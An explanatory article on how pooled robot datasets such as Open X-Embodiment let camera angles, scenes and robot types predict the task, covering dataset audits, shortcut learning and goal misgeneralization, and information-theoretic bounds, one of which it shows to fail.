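# Spurious task cues in robot policies trained on pooled multi-robot datasets

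## How pooled robot datasets can give the task away

A spurious task cue is a feature of a robot's situation, such as its camera angle, that predicted the task in the training data but does not define the task. Such cues matter because researchers now train a single model for robot arms on a pooled dataset, which combines recordings from dozens of laboratories. Each laboratory contributed its own robot, its own room and usually a short list of tasks, so the look of the room can be enough to identify the task. Training then does little to make the model use the instruction a person gives it.

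### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these models learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records what the camera sees and what the arm does. Each recording is called a demonstration, or trajectory. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training data as a set of successful trajectories, each with an image, the gripper's pose and an action for every time step. During training, the model predicts an action from each image, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the difference between that action and the demonstrator's. The only training signal is how closely the model's actions match the recorded ones. Nobody specifies a goal, and the model gets no reward for finishing the task.

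A robot policy is a rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. Laboratories used to train a separate policy for each robot, and often for each task. A generalist robot policy is one model for many tasks, so it needs an instruction in words as well as an image. Google's RT-1, from 2022, was an early example. The version trained in *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) takes the last 15 images and a sentence and returns seven numbers, three for the position of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. An eighth output ends the episode. The range of each number is divided into 256 bins, and the model selects a bin for each number much as a language model selects the next word. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats three to ten times a second.

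A vision-language-action model (VLA) does the same job but starts from a model that has already learned from images and text, mostly from the web. RT-2, from 2023, wrote each action as a short string of numbers in plain text, so an existing vision-language model could output movements in the same way as words. The web data was meant to supply knowledge of objects and language that robot recordings lack. The largest version in O'Neill and colleagues' work had 55 billion parameters, compared with 35 million for RT-1, and was trained on roughly equal parts web and robot data. VLAs have changed a good deal since, but their inputs and outputs are much the same. *RoboThink* (2026) describes them as mapping camera images and an instruction to chunks of several consecutive actions.

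### How Open X-Embodiment came together

Text and pictures are abundant on the web, but robot demonstrations are scarce because a person has to operate the robot for each one. The number of robots that people can operate and the length of each recording limit the supply. According to Google DeepMind's *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, the reason for pooling was that a sufficiently varied dataset was too expensive for any single laboratory to collect.

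Open X-Embodiment (OXE), which Google DeepMind and its academic partners released in 2023, combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in one file format. ("Embodiment" is the field's word for a robot's body, including its arm, its gripper and its way of moving.) The laboratories had collected these sub-datasets for their own projects, without a common plan for which tasks to film from which angle. For training, O'Neill and colleagues chose one camera view from each sub-dataset, resized the images and converted the actions to the seven-number format. They did not align the camera positions, and noted that the views still differed substantially between sub-datasets.

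The sub-datasets are narrow for practical reasons. A research arm and its cameras are usually fixed in place, and moving them between recordings takes work. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points to this difficulty in varying scenes and viewpoints. It also points to the habit of choosing the skills before recording begins, which leaves most OXE sub-datasets with fewer than ten distinct tasks. Ji and colleagues describe most of the sub-datasets as a single robot in a fixed environment.

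The OXE paper recognizes this problem. It argues that each dataset might be too narrow alone, but that the union of all of them would cover far more variation in environments and robots. That holds for any one factor on its own. The union contains many camera angles and many tasks, but it need not contain many camera angles for each task, and the trouble with spurious cues starts with this lack of variation within tasks.

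Pooling did bring gains. On five small sub-datasets, the pooled version of RT-1 had a mean success rate 50% higher than the methods that the contributing laboratories had developed for their own data, although on two large ones this small model did worse than an RT-1 trained on each alone. O'Neill and colleagues also tested RT-2 on Google's own robot, using skills that were missing from that robot's training data but present in Bridge, another robot's sub-dataset. RT-2 succeeded 75.8% of the time when trained on the pooled data, 42.8% when they removed Bridge from the pool, and 27.3% when trained on the Google robot's data only. Spurious cues therefore do not always prevent a policy from transferring skills between robots.

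Octo, OpenVLA and π0, three widely used policies of 2024, all used data from OXE. According to Xing and colleagues, leading policies of 2025 such as π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoid OXE and rely on more controlled collections, where the developers deliberately hold some factors fixed and vary others. OXE is still in use, though, and Ji and colleagues released an enlarged version in 2025.

### Two laboratories, two tasks

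In a hypothetical example, laboratories A and B have identical robot arms and benches, and each bench holds a small cabinet and a cup. Laboratory A records 100 demonstrations of opening the cabinet's drawer, all with a camera on the left. Laboratory B records 100 demonstrations of lifting the cup, all with a camera on the right. The pooled dataset contains all 200 demonstrations, each labeled with the correct instruction, "open the drawer" or "lift the cup".

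At least two rules fit this pooled dataset. The robot could follow the written instruction (the instruction rule), or it could open the drawer whenever the camera view is from the left and lift the cup whenever it is from the right (the camera rule).

| Camera | Instruction | Demonstrations | Instruction rule | Camera rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | open the drawer | 100 | opens the drawer | opens the drawer |
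| right | lift the cup | 100 | lifts the cup | lifts the cup |
| left | lift the cup | 0 | lifts the cup | opens the drawer |
| right | open the drawer | 0 | opens the drawer | lifts the cup |

Training error cannot distinguish a policy that follows the instruction from one that follows the camera side. Suppose the arm's first movement in each recording is toward either the drawer or the cup. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. A model with no information about the task can do no better than give each movement a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per recording. Knowing the camera side removes that loss entirely, since the arm heads for the drawer in every recording from the left. Knowing the instruction would remove the same bit, so a model that uses both does no better than one that uses the camera side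 alone. Real demonstrations also differ in speed and path, so the error never reaches zero, but the remaining error is the same for both policies.

Testing the policy on recordings held back from training cannot show whether it follows the instruction, because these recordings come from the same two laboratories and have the same pairing. A live trial in laboratory A with the instruction "open the drawer" has the same problem. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) makes the general point that when scene and instruction suggest the same behaviour, success cannot distinguish following the instruction from inferring the task from the scene. Only trials like those in the last two rows of the table can. These are swapped tests, in which a task meets a camera angle or scene that training paired with another task. More data of the same sort would not help, since ten thousand more drawer recordings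 from the left would fit the camera rule just as well.

A model need not adopt the camera rule in the example. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the same model's parameters both score well in training but differ on new data. Which one training reaches depends on chance and on the model's inductive bias, the tendency toward certain solutions that comes from its architecture and training method. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance once the positions no longer matched, because it had sorted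 the pictures by position and ignored shape. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely insensitive to a shape's position, could not have learned to sort them this way.

A robot policy is plausibly more likely to learn the camera rule than to follow the instruction. Moving the camera alters nearly every pixel, while the two instructions differ by only a few words, and Xing and colleagues suspect that networks pick up the larger difference first. They also tested a setup very close to the invented example on a real arm. The task was to fetch one bag under the left camera and another under the right, with both bags always on the table. When they swapped the pairing, π0 followed the camera rather than the instruction.

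### Cues a policy needs and cues it should ignore

A very similar problem has occurred in medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia using each hospital's rate of the disease. The camera rule works the same way, with the laboratory in place of the hospital and its task list in place of the pneumonia rate.

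The obvious remedy, stopping the policy from recognising the laboratory, would break a policy trained on OXE because the seven numbers of an action do not mean the same thing throughout the dataset. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the coordinate frames, and they let the values stand for absolute positions, relative positions or velocities, depending on what each laboratory had used. A value of 0.1 in the first slot might mean "move ten centimetres forward from here" for one robot, "go to the point ten centimetres from the base" for another, and a speed for a third. The team also rescaled each sub-dataset's actions separately, so the output has to be converted back differently for each robot. The model receives only images and an instruction, with no separate label for the control convention, so it has to infer the convention from the images.

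The camera angle also has a legitimate use. When a cup appears in the middle of the image, its position relative to the arm depends on whether the camera is on the left or the right, so a policy that ignored the angle would miss the cup.

The same feature can therefore be necessary for one part of a policy's behavior and spurious for another. In the two-laboratory example, a good policy uses the camera side to locate the cup and the sentence to determine that the cup is the object to lift. A policy is at fault if it uses the robot's identity, the room or the viewpoint to choose the task. Evidence that a policy's internal state encodes the laboratory does not prove that the policy is faulty, so a test has to examine which task the robot carries out.

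### Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. Xing and colleagues adapt this idea to robots by dividing the factors that shape an observation into task-relevant factors *u*, such as the instruction and the positions of objects, and task-irrelevant factors *v*, such as viewpoint and background. If *x* is the observation, *y* the action and π the policy, shortcut learning means that π(*y*|*x*) differs from π(*y*|*u*), that is, the irrelevant factors influence the action. A policy can learn shortcuts when *u* and *v* are not independent in the training data, and in the two-laboratory example they are completely dependent.

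The definition is too strict for OXE if applied literally, because viewpoint and robot type do affect the correct action, for the reasons just given. It fits the problem better to say that a policy takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious task cue to choose what to do. Under this narrower definition, a policy that scales its movement to suit the robot in the picture isn't taking a shortcut. Three policies trained on OXE did take one in a simulated test by Xing and colleagues, when they picked up a coke can after being told to put a spoon on a towel.

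That robot reached skilfully for a can, and researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization: the abilities carry over to a new situation, but the behaviour fits a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a video-game agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end, often past the coin. Shah and colleagues extended the term from reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to any kind of learning, including imitation. Their definition does not require the system to have anything like a desire, but the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they judge by whether a little further training would bring the ability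 out. A policy that has never lifted a cup seen from the left might fail that condition, and its drawer-opening would then partly reflect a lack of skill.

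## What measurements of the training data show

The drawer and cup example is extreme because its two laboratories share neither a camera angle nor a task. Researchers can measure how closely a real pooled dataset resembles it without training a policy. Xing and colleagues did this for Magic Soup++, a selection of 27 OXE sub-datasets that Octo, OpenVLA and π0 all used. The selection leaves out lower-quality sub-datasets, so the audit covers the part of OXE that developers thought good enough to train on.

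The audit measures two properties. Diversity is how much a factor, such as the look of the scene, varies within one sub-dataset. Disparity is how far apart the sub-datasets are on that factor. A pooled dataset with low diversity and high disparity is fragmented, meaning its sub-datasets each vary little and barely overlap.

### The two metrics

Xing and colleagues compared images using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks trained on very large image collections. Each turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and similar images get vectors that lie close together. The networks pick up somewhat different information, so the team joined each image's two vectors into one. They used only the first frame of each episode, because later frames usually differ little from it. They converted the instructions to vectors with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They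 then scaled every vector to length one.

The diversity of a sub-dataset *D* is

diversity(*D*) = 1 / E[ exp(−*t* ‖*u* − *v*‖²) ], with *u* and *v* drawn at random from *D*.

The exponential turns the squared distance between two images into a similarity, which is 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. E is the average over all pairs. If every image in a sub-dataset were identical, the average similarity would be 1 and the diversity score would also be 1, its minimum. If the sub-dataset held ten equally common scenes that looked nothing like one another, with identical images within each scene, one random pair in ten would match and the score would be close to 10. The score therefore roughly counts distinct scenes.

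Disparity applies the same similarity to images from different sub-datasets. For *m* sub-datasets,

disparity = *m*(*m* − 1) / Σ E[ exp(−*t* ‖*u* − *v*‖²) ], with *u* from *D*ᵢ and *v* from *D*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with *i* ≠ *j*. There are *m*(*m* − 1) of these, so disparity is one divided by the average similarity across sub-datasets.

The constant *t*, the temperature, determines how close two images must be to count as similar. Squared distances between vectors of length one run from 0 to 4, and the formula gives these similarities:

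| Squared distance | Similarity at *t* = 2 | Similarity at *t* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |

Xing and colleagues compared diversity at a temperature of 20, where only near-duplicates contribute to the average, and report that the choice of temperature does not change the general trend. The choice does matter for disparity, so they computed it over a range of temperatures.

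### Narrow sub-datasets that lie far apart

For comparison, the team ran the same measurements on ten datasets used to train image models and vision-language models, including ImageNet, COCO and LAION-400M. All the OXE sub-datasets were markedly less diverse in both images and text, even DROID, whose makers set out to maximise variety. According to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), DROID covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings, yet its diversity was several orders of magnitude below that of the image datasets.

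That gap is partly due to the metric. A collection of 564 equally common scenes, with near-identical first frames in each, could score no higher than about 564, while a web collection with almost no near-duplicates has no such ceiling. Web images also show animals, streets and food, which are irrelevant to a robot arm working at a table. The image collections are therefore more useful as a reference for interpreting the scores than as a target for robot datasets. For spurious task cues, whether the sub-datasets overlap matters more than the size of this gap.

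The OXE sub-datasets barely overlap in their image features. Xing and colleagues mapped these features with t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The image collections intermingled on the map, while the OXE sub-datasets formed separate clusters, and some split into several.

OXE had higher disparity than the image collections at high temperatures but lower disparity at low temperatures. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of distances between robot images. Almost all of the images show a tabletop in a room, so no two are extremely different, but images from different laboratories are rarely near-duplicates.

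The order can flip as the temperature *t* rises, as an invented example shows. In this example, any two robot images from different sub-datasets have a squared distance of 0.8. Among web collections, 5% of cross-collection pairs are close, at 0.2, and the rest are far apart, at 1.4. At *t* = 1 the disparity is 2.2 for the robot data and 3.6 for the web data. At *t* = 20 it is about 9 million for the robot data and 1,100 for the web data, because the few close pairs now determine the web result. High temperatures are the relevant ones for shortcuts because the concern is whether a policy ever sees nearly the same view in two sub-datasets.

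Xing and colleagues also divide disparity by diversity to get a single measure of fragmentation. The ratio compares the similarity of images from the same sub-dataset with the similarity of images from different sub-datasets. They describe the OXE sub-datasets as behaving like isolated points, whereas a cohesive dataset would fill the space between them.

### Few shared tasks, but similar instructions

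The audit also found 182,158 distinct tasks across the 27 sub-datasets, of which 165 (about 0.09%) occur in more than one sub-dataset. Only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of sub-datasets (3.70%) have any task in common. Since most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, a few large ones must supply nearly all of the total.

Language Table, a collection of recordings in which a robot pushes coloured blocks around a table, probably supplies most of the distinct commands in OXE. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) reports 127,370 distinct commands in Language Table, which would be 70% of the OXE total if the two counts are comparable. Many of these commands differ only slightly, for example in which block the robot should slide a red star toward.

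Xing and colleagues equate tasks with distinct instructions, so their task count seems to depend on wording. If one laboratory wrote "pick up the cup" and another "lift the cup", the count would show no overlap, so 165 probably understates how many tasks the sub-datasets share. Within a sub-dataset, paraphrases inflate the number of tasks, so those with fewer than ten instructions also have fewer than ten tasks.

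Instructions from different sub-datasets rarely match exactly, but they are closer together in CLIP's feature space than texts from different image collections are. Xing and colleagues attribute this similarity to the skills that laboratories share, mostly picking, placing, opening and closing, and to the uniform way people write commands in one domain. Wanna and colleagues' audit of the language supports that explanation. Only four words appeared in all the datasets whose vocabularies they compared: "move", "close", "open" and "pick". To measure how many different things a dataset's sentences are about, they also counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among its sentence vectors. The last row of the table is OASST2, a set of requests that volunteers wrote for chatbots.

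| Dataset | Distinct commands | Distinct words | Directions for 95% of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 33 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 | 42 |
| Bridge (original release) | 11,693 | 1,189 | 125 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 928 | 86 |
| OASST2 | 39,301 | 35,445 | 254 |

Language Table has eleven times as many commands as Bridge but needs fewer directions, so the number of commands is a poor guide to the variety of tasks. Manipulation data can have more varied language. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) compares the nouns, verbs and adjectives in several datasets and finds a wider vocabulary in its own, which is made from videos of people's everyday activities, than in the robot datasets.

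The sub-datasets in OXE differ far more in their images than in their language instructions, so Xing and colleagues suspect that policies learn the visual differences first.

### Cues inside a single sub-dataset

Some sub-datasets are themselves fragmented, and Xing and colleagues describe three with different patterns. In Language Table, the images fall into clusters because the lighting changed from time to time. These clusters are harmless because the tasks did not change with the lighting, so a policy could not use the lighting to infer the task.

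Berkeley AutoLab recorded its UR5 sub-dataset one task at a time, while people moved around in the background. As a result, changes in the background unintentionally coincided with changes of task, and a policy could use the background to guess the task.

In CMU Stretch, a sub-dataset named after a mobile robot, each scene has its own tasks. The sub-dataset therefore amounts to several smaller ones that share only the robot. Adding a scene increases visual diversity, but it also increases the number of scenes from which a policy can infer the task.

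A diversity score alone would not distinguish these cases. Scene variety helps only if the task varies independently of the scene, which can only be checked by looking at tasks and scenes together. Xing and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes this independence within each sub-dataset. They call the assumption approximately valid, but it fails for the UR5 and Stretch recordings, where scene and task are too strongly linked.

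Objects can also reveal the task. Wanna and colleagues labelled the RT-1 commands by hand and counted which verbs went with which objects. Robots often picked up the banana but never moved it to another place on the table, and they knocked over mostly can-shaped objects. A policy trained on these recordings could infer "pick" from the sight of a banana. Wanna and colleagues suggest that such pairings might eventually lead a model to ignore the command, but they did not train a policy to test this.

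### Four robots supply most of the data

The robot itself is another possible cue. Ji and colleagues report that the Franka, xArm, Kuka iiwa and Google Robot supply over 85% of the real trajectories in OXE. Many of the other robot types appear in only one or two sub-datasets.

When a robot is rare in the pooled data, its arm can be enough to identify the sub-dataset, and so a short list of possible tasks. Many laboratories own a Franka arm, so a policy that sees one would also need the room or the camera angle to narrow down the task. Ji and colleagues worry that a policy will overfit to combinations of robot and scene, so they built an enlarged dataset by painting other robots into the recordings.

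The 85% figure is based on the number of recordings, but developers decide how often to sample each sub-dataset in training. They can also leave some out, as O'Neill and colleagues did when they trained on 11 filtered sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues point to Re-Mix, a method that learns how heavily to sample each sub-dataset. Policies did better when Re-Mix reduced the weight of the Kuka and cable-routing data, which Xing and colleagues consider fragmented, and increased the weight of Toto, a more cohesive sub-dataset. However, Re-Mix did not choose weights based on fragmentation, so its results are consistent with their explanation but do not test it.

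### What the audit could not measure

The image features describe the whole first frame, so they mix the room and camera angle with the objects the robot has to handle. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure variety in task-relevant factors, such as the target object's position or how the gripper can grasp it, because nobody has labelled these on a large scale. A sub-dataset filmed from one fixed camera, with a cup in hundreds of places, might get a low diversity score even though its variety is useful.

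Later work shows how much the choice of features matters. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, collected more than 2,300 variations of three families of tasks on a two-armed robot and measured how far each variation shifted the feature vector. Some variations changed only the appearance of the scene, for instance by adding irrelevant objects, while others required the robot to move differently, for instance because the target object had moved. In a pick-and-place task, the distances for the two kinds of variation overlapped when the features came from SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, successors to the networks in the OXE audit. Features from inside VLAs separated the two kinds better, and the best features came from a model trained on thousands of hours of data from that type of robot.

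The distances in the OXE audit therefore do not show whether two sub-datasets differ only in appearance or also in what the robot must do. This is less of a problem for finding visual cues than for deciding which differences a dataset should keep, because spurious cues are usually differences in appearance, which these networks detect well.

Using only first frames also has a drawback, since they show the scene but none of the motion. Gao and colleagues, who also worked from initial images, point out that some differences between tasks appear only during execution, for example when a robot inserts a part with high precision.

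The largest limitation of these measurements is that they do not identify which cues in a dataset a policy uses. The diversity, disparity and task counts of OXE are the same whichever model trains on it, but models with different architectures or starting points might rely on different features. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not identify which correlations a policy trained on OXE exploits.

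### Newer pooled datasets

Collections from 2025 and 2026 are larger, and their makers describe the contents in more detail. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) assesses its diversity on five axes: robot, task, object, information and simulation. Separate scores for each axis do not show whether the factors vary independently, and in the CMU Stretch dataset they do not.

*ABot-M0* (2026), from AMAP CV Lab, describes a pool of more than six million trajectories from six public datasets, with over 20 types of robot. Despite the pool's size, roughly 83% of it comes from OXE. A version of OXE with painted-in robots makes up 67% of the volume and OXE itself is the second-largest part, while the other four datasets together supply about 17.2%. Painting in a different arm changes the robot but keeps the original scene and task, so it can weaken the link between robot and task but not the link between room and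 task.

AgiBot World has over a million demonstrations, all recorded with one type of two-armed robot and one camera configuration. Because the robot and camera setup never change, they cannot reveal the task within that dataset. When developers pool it with other datasets, however, the robot's appearance identifies the dataset, and the policy can use that to narrow down the task.

The AMAP team also found faulty instructions, some of them empty, some nonsensical and others in French, Spanish or Chinese. After checking text, images and actions, the team discarded about 16% of the trajectories. They warn that a model trained on badly aligned text effectively becomes a vision-action model, which acts on the image without proper grounding in language. When an instruction is empty, the image is the only guide to the task, so faulty text, like a spurious cue, encourages the model to infer the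 task from the image.

They also compared sampling two-armed demonstrations from the pool equally by trajectory, by robot and by task. When they sampled by trajectory, AgiBot's single robot type dominated. Sampling by task gave a better balance of robots and covered new skills faster, and the resulting model had the lowest error in predicting actions on held-back recordings from each of three datasets. After further training for LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark, the difference was small, with scores of 72.4 for sampling by task, 71.6 by robot and 71.3 by trajectory. Resampling reuses existing recordings, so it cannot add combinations of room and task that no laboratory filmed.

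## When a camera angle or scene predicts the task

For simplified datasets, information theory can measure how much a camera angle reveals about the task, which the distances between images in the OXE audit do not. Xing and colleagues used it to derive two results on how the make-up of a pooled dataset ties the task to an irrelevant factor. Both results concern only the data. Whether a policy uses that factor as a cue also depends on how training works, which needs a separate argument.

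### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A dataset with two equally common tasks has a task entropy of 1 bit, four equally common tasks have 2 bits, and eight have 3. With a single task the entropy is 0. Unequal frequencies lower it: two tasks in a 90/10 split have only 0.47 bits, because a guess at the common task is usually right. For a factor *u* whose values occur with probability *p*(*u*), the formula is

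H(*u*) = −Σ *p*(*u*) log₂ *p*(*u*).

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one factor reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(*u*, *v*) = H(*u*) − H(*u* | *v*),

where H(*u* | *v*) is the uncertainty about *u* that remains after learning *v*. In the example of the two laboratories, a recording is equally likely to show the drawer or the cup, so the task entropy is 1 bit. The camera side settles the task and leaves 0 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If each laboratory had recorded both tasks equally often, the camera side would leave the whole bit of uncertainty in place, and the mutual information would be 0.

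### Two sub-datasets with nothing in common

Xing and colleagues model a pooled dataset as two sub-datasets of equal weight. Each recording has a task-relevant factor *u*, here the task, and an irrelevant factor *v*, here the camera view. They assume that *u* and *v* are independent within each sub-dataset, so if you know which laboratory a recording came from, the view gives no further information about the task. Their Proposition 3.1 covers the case where the two sub-datasets have no tasks or views in common.

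The proof is short. No task occurs in both laboratories, so the uncertainty about a recording's task has two parts: which laboratory made it, which is 1 bit, and which of that laboratory's tasks it shows. Writing H(*u*₁) and H(*u*₂) for the task entropies inside the two sub-datasets,

H(*u*) = 1 + ½ [H(*u*₁) + H(*u*₂)],

and the same holds for the view. Seeing the view identifies the laboratory and so removes 1 bit. By the independence assumption it removes nothing else, which makes the mutual information exactly 1 bit. To get a score between 0 and 1, they divide this by the average of H(*u*) and H(*v*):

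normalized information = 2 I(*u*, *v*) / [H(*u*) + H(*v*)] = 4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* = H(*u*₁) + H(*u*₂) + H(*v*₁) + H(*v*₂) is the total variety inside the sub-datasets.

Each sub-dataset in the drawer-and-cup data has one task and one view, so all four entropies are 0, *C* is 0, and the score is 1. If each laboratory instead had four equally common tasks and four equally common views of its own, each entropy would be 2 bits, *C* would be 8, and the score would fall to 4/12, or 0.33.

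The mutual information stays at 1 bit however large *C* becomes. With eight tasks in the pool, a policy can still identify the laboratory from the view and rule out four tasks, but it has to get the remaining 2 bits elsewhere, most obviously from the instruction. Variety within a sub-dataset therefore leaves the view just as informative about the laboratory but reduces its share of the information needed to identify the task.

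By the same reasoning, if *m* equally weighted sub-datasets share no tasks or views, knowing the view removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty about the task, which is 4.75 bits for 27 sub-datasets. If each has four tasks and four views, the score rises from 0.33 for two sub-datasets to 0.70 for 27. Adding another laboratory with a short task list and its own camera angles therefore strengthens the link between view and task in the pool. This is consistent with Xing and colleagues' warning that adding similarly fragmented data can harm generalization.

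The normalized score has a weakness, because it adds task variety and view variety as if they were interchangeable. Suppose each laboratory records one task from sixteen equally common camera angles. The view entropies are then 4 bits each, so *C* is 8 and the score is 0.33, the same as with four tasks and four views. But now every view belongs to exactly one task, so a policy could choose the task from the view without error. Extra camera angles might still discourage a real network from using the cue, for example because a rule that covers many angles is harder to learn. But the formula doesn't account for learning, so a lower score obtained this way is not evidence of such an effect.

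The formula also assumes that view and task are independent within each sub-dataset, which is not true of the CMU Stretch recordings and some other parts of OXE. When view and task are dependent, the mutual information is 1 bit plus the average of the information they share within the two sub-datasets. If the laboratories with four tasks and four views each gave every task its own view, the view would remove all 3 bits of task uncertainty. The true score would be 1, but *C* would still be 8 and the formula would still give 0.33. For recordings like these, 4/(*C* + 4) understates the problem, and the error grows with the number of scenes.

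### A task that both views share

Proposition 3.2 deals with sub-datasets that do overlap. Let *O* be the sum of four shares: for each sub-dataset, the share of recordings whose task also occurs in the other one, and the share whose view does. *O* is 0 when nothing overlaps and 4 when everything does. Xing and colleagues state that

normalized information ≤ (4 − *O*) / (*C* + 4 − *O*).

When *O* = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula, and as *O* approaches 4, the limit falls to 0. More overlap should therefore weaken the spurious link, and complete overlap should remove it.

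Adding a third task that both laboratories record lowers the normalized score from 1 to 0.4. In this example, each laboratory also records the robot wiping the table, as often as it records its own task. Laboratory A has drawer and wiping recordings from the left, and laboratory B has cup and wiping recordings from the right. In the pool, half the recordings show wiping, a quarter the drawer and a quarter the cup, so the task entropy is 1.5 bits. Once the view is known, two equally likely tasks remain, so the remaining entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.5 bits. The view entropy is 1 bit, so the normalized score is 2 × 0.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.4. This is below the bound, which is 0.6 here (*C* is 2 and *O* is 1).

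The camera rule no longer fits the training data. When the camera is on the left, a policy that uses only the camera angle would have to guess between the drawer and wiping and would be wrong half the time, so the policy needs at least some of the instruction.

The policy does not need to use the whole instruction, though. It could wipe whenever the instruction contains "wipe" and otherwise do whatever the camera side suggests. This policy fits every recording in the pool, but it opens the drawer when someone asks for the cup from the left, because no recording pairs that request with that view. The shared task therefore removes the simplest shortcut but still allows this slightly more complicated one. Xing and colleagues used the same design on a real arm, where a third object recorded from both viewpoints did end the shortcut. π0 evidently did not learn the more complicated rule in that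 test, though the mathematics alone could not have guaranteed this.

### Where the overlap bound fails

The bound measures overlap by whether a task or view occurs in both sub-datasets, regardless of whether it is equally common in both. A counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows why frequency matters. Two laboratories each record both tasks from the left and the right. In laboratory A, 90% of recordings show the drawer and 90% come from the left. In laboratory B, 10% show the drawer and 10% come from the left. Task and camera side are independent within each laboratory, as the model requires.

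Every task and every view occurs in both places, so *O* is 4 and the bound gives 0. According to the bound, then, the view should reveal nothing about the task. The actual pool looks different:

| | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 41% | 9% |
| Cup | 9% | 41% |

The 41% for the drawer task seen from the left is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 in laboratory A and 0.1 × 0.1 in laboratory B. Without the camera view, the two tasks are equally likely. Given the left view, the probability of the drawer task is 82%, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 0.32 bits, and the normalized score is also 0.32 because both entropies are 1 bit, so the bound does not hold.

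The error lies in how the preprint's proof treats shared values. For a task that occurs in both sub-datasets, the proof replaces a ratio of probabilities in the pool with the same ratio inside one sub-dataset. Inside one sub-dataset the ratio is 1, by independence, so its logarithm is 0 and the term disappears. In the pool the ratio generally differs from 1. For two equally weighted sub-datasets the exact difference is

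*p*(*u*, *v*) − *p*(*u*) *p*(*v*) = ¼ [*p*₁(*u*) − *p*₂(*u*)] [*p*₁(*v*) − *p*₂(*v*)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the frequencies in the two sub-datasets. In the counterexample the right-hand side for the drawer from the left is ¼ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the gap between the 41% in the table and the 25% that independence would give. The terms that the proof drops vanish when the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, as wiping was in the previous example, and that is why the bound held there. The proof does not require equal frequencies, since it keeps separate symbols for the two.

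The identity also suggests a fix, because its right-hand side is zero whenever either factor in brackets is zero. If both laboratories use the left and right cameras in the same proportions, the view gives no information about the task, even if the laboratories have no tasks in common. A few demonstrations of shared tasks help little if the rest of each sub-dataset stays lopsided. So a developer who finds that two sub-datasets share a task still has to count how often each contains it, and the sampling weights used in training change those counts.

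The failure of Proposition 3.2 matters less for OXE as it stands, because OXE's sub-datasets have almost no tasks in common. The pool is therefore close to the case without overlap, which Proposition 3.1 describes correctly. The bound in Proposition 3.2 is more misleading as a guide to repairing a dataset, because it improves as much with a small overlap as with a large one.

### How much the instruction can add to the image

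Another way to look at the problem starts from the instruction instead of the sub-datasets. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, a paper on training VLAs to follow instructions, consider the information that the demonstrated actions carry about the instruction ℓ once the image is known. They write the image as *v*, which here covers everything the camera sees, objects included, and the action as *a*. The quantity cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image:

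I(ℓ; *a* | *v*) = H(ℓ | *v*) − H(ℓ | *a*, *v*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*).

The inequality holds because the subtracted term measures uncertainty and so is never negative. If the image already determines the instruction, H(ℓ | *v*) is 0 and the actions can add no information about the instruction.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. That reduction is the most that using the instruction could lower the usual training loss, so the bound also limits this improvement. In the drawer-and-cup data the limit is 0 bits, so, as noted earlier, a policy using both cues does no better than one using only the camera side.

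The cap separates cases that the normalized score combines. In the table below, each task has one instruction, and the camera view is the only information the image provides.

| Contents of the two sub-datasets | Information between view and task (bits) | Normalized score | Uncertainty left after seeing the view (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one view each, none shared | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One task and sixteen views each, none shared | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
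| Four tasks and four views each, none shared | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| One view each, one own task, one shared task | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Same two tasks and two views, split 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

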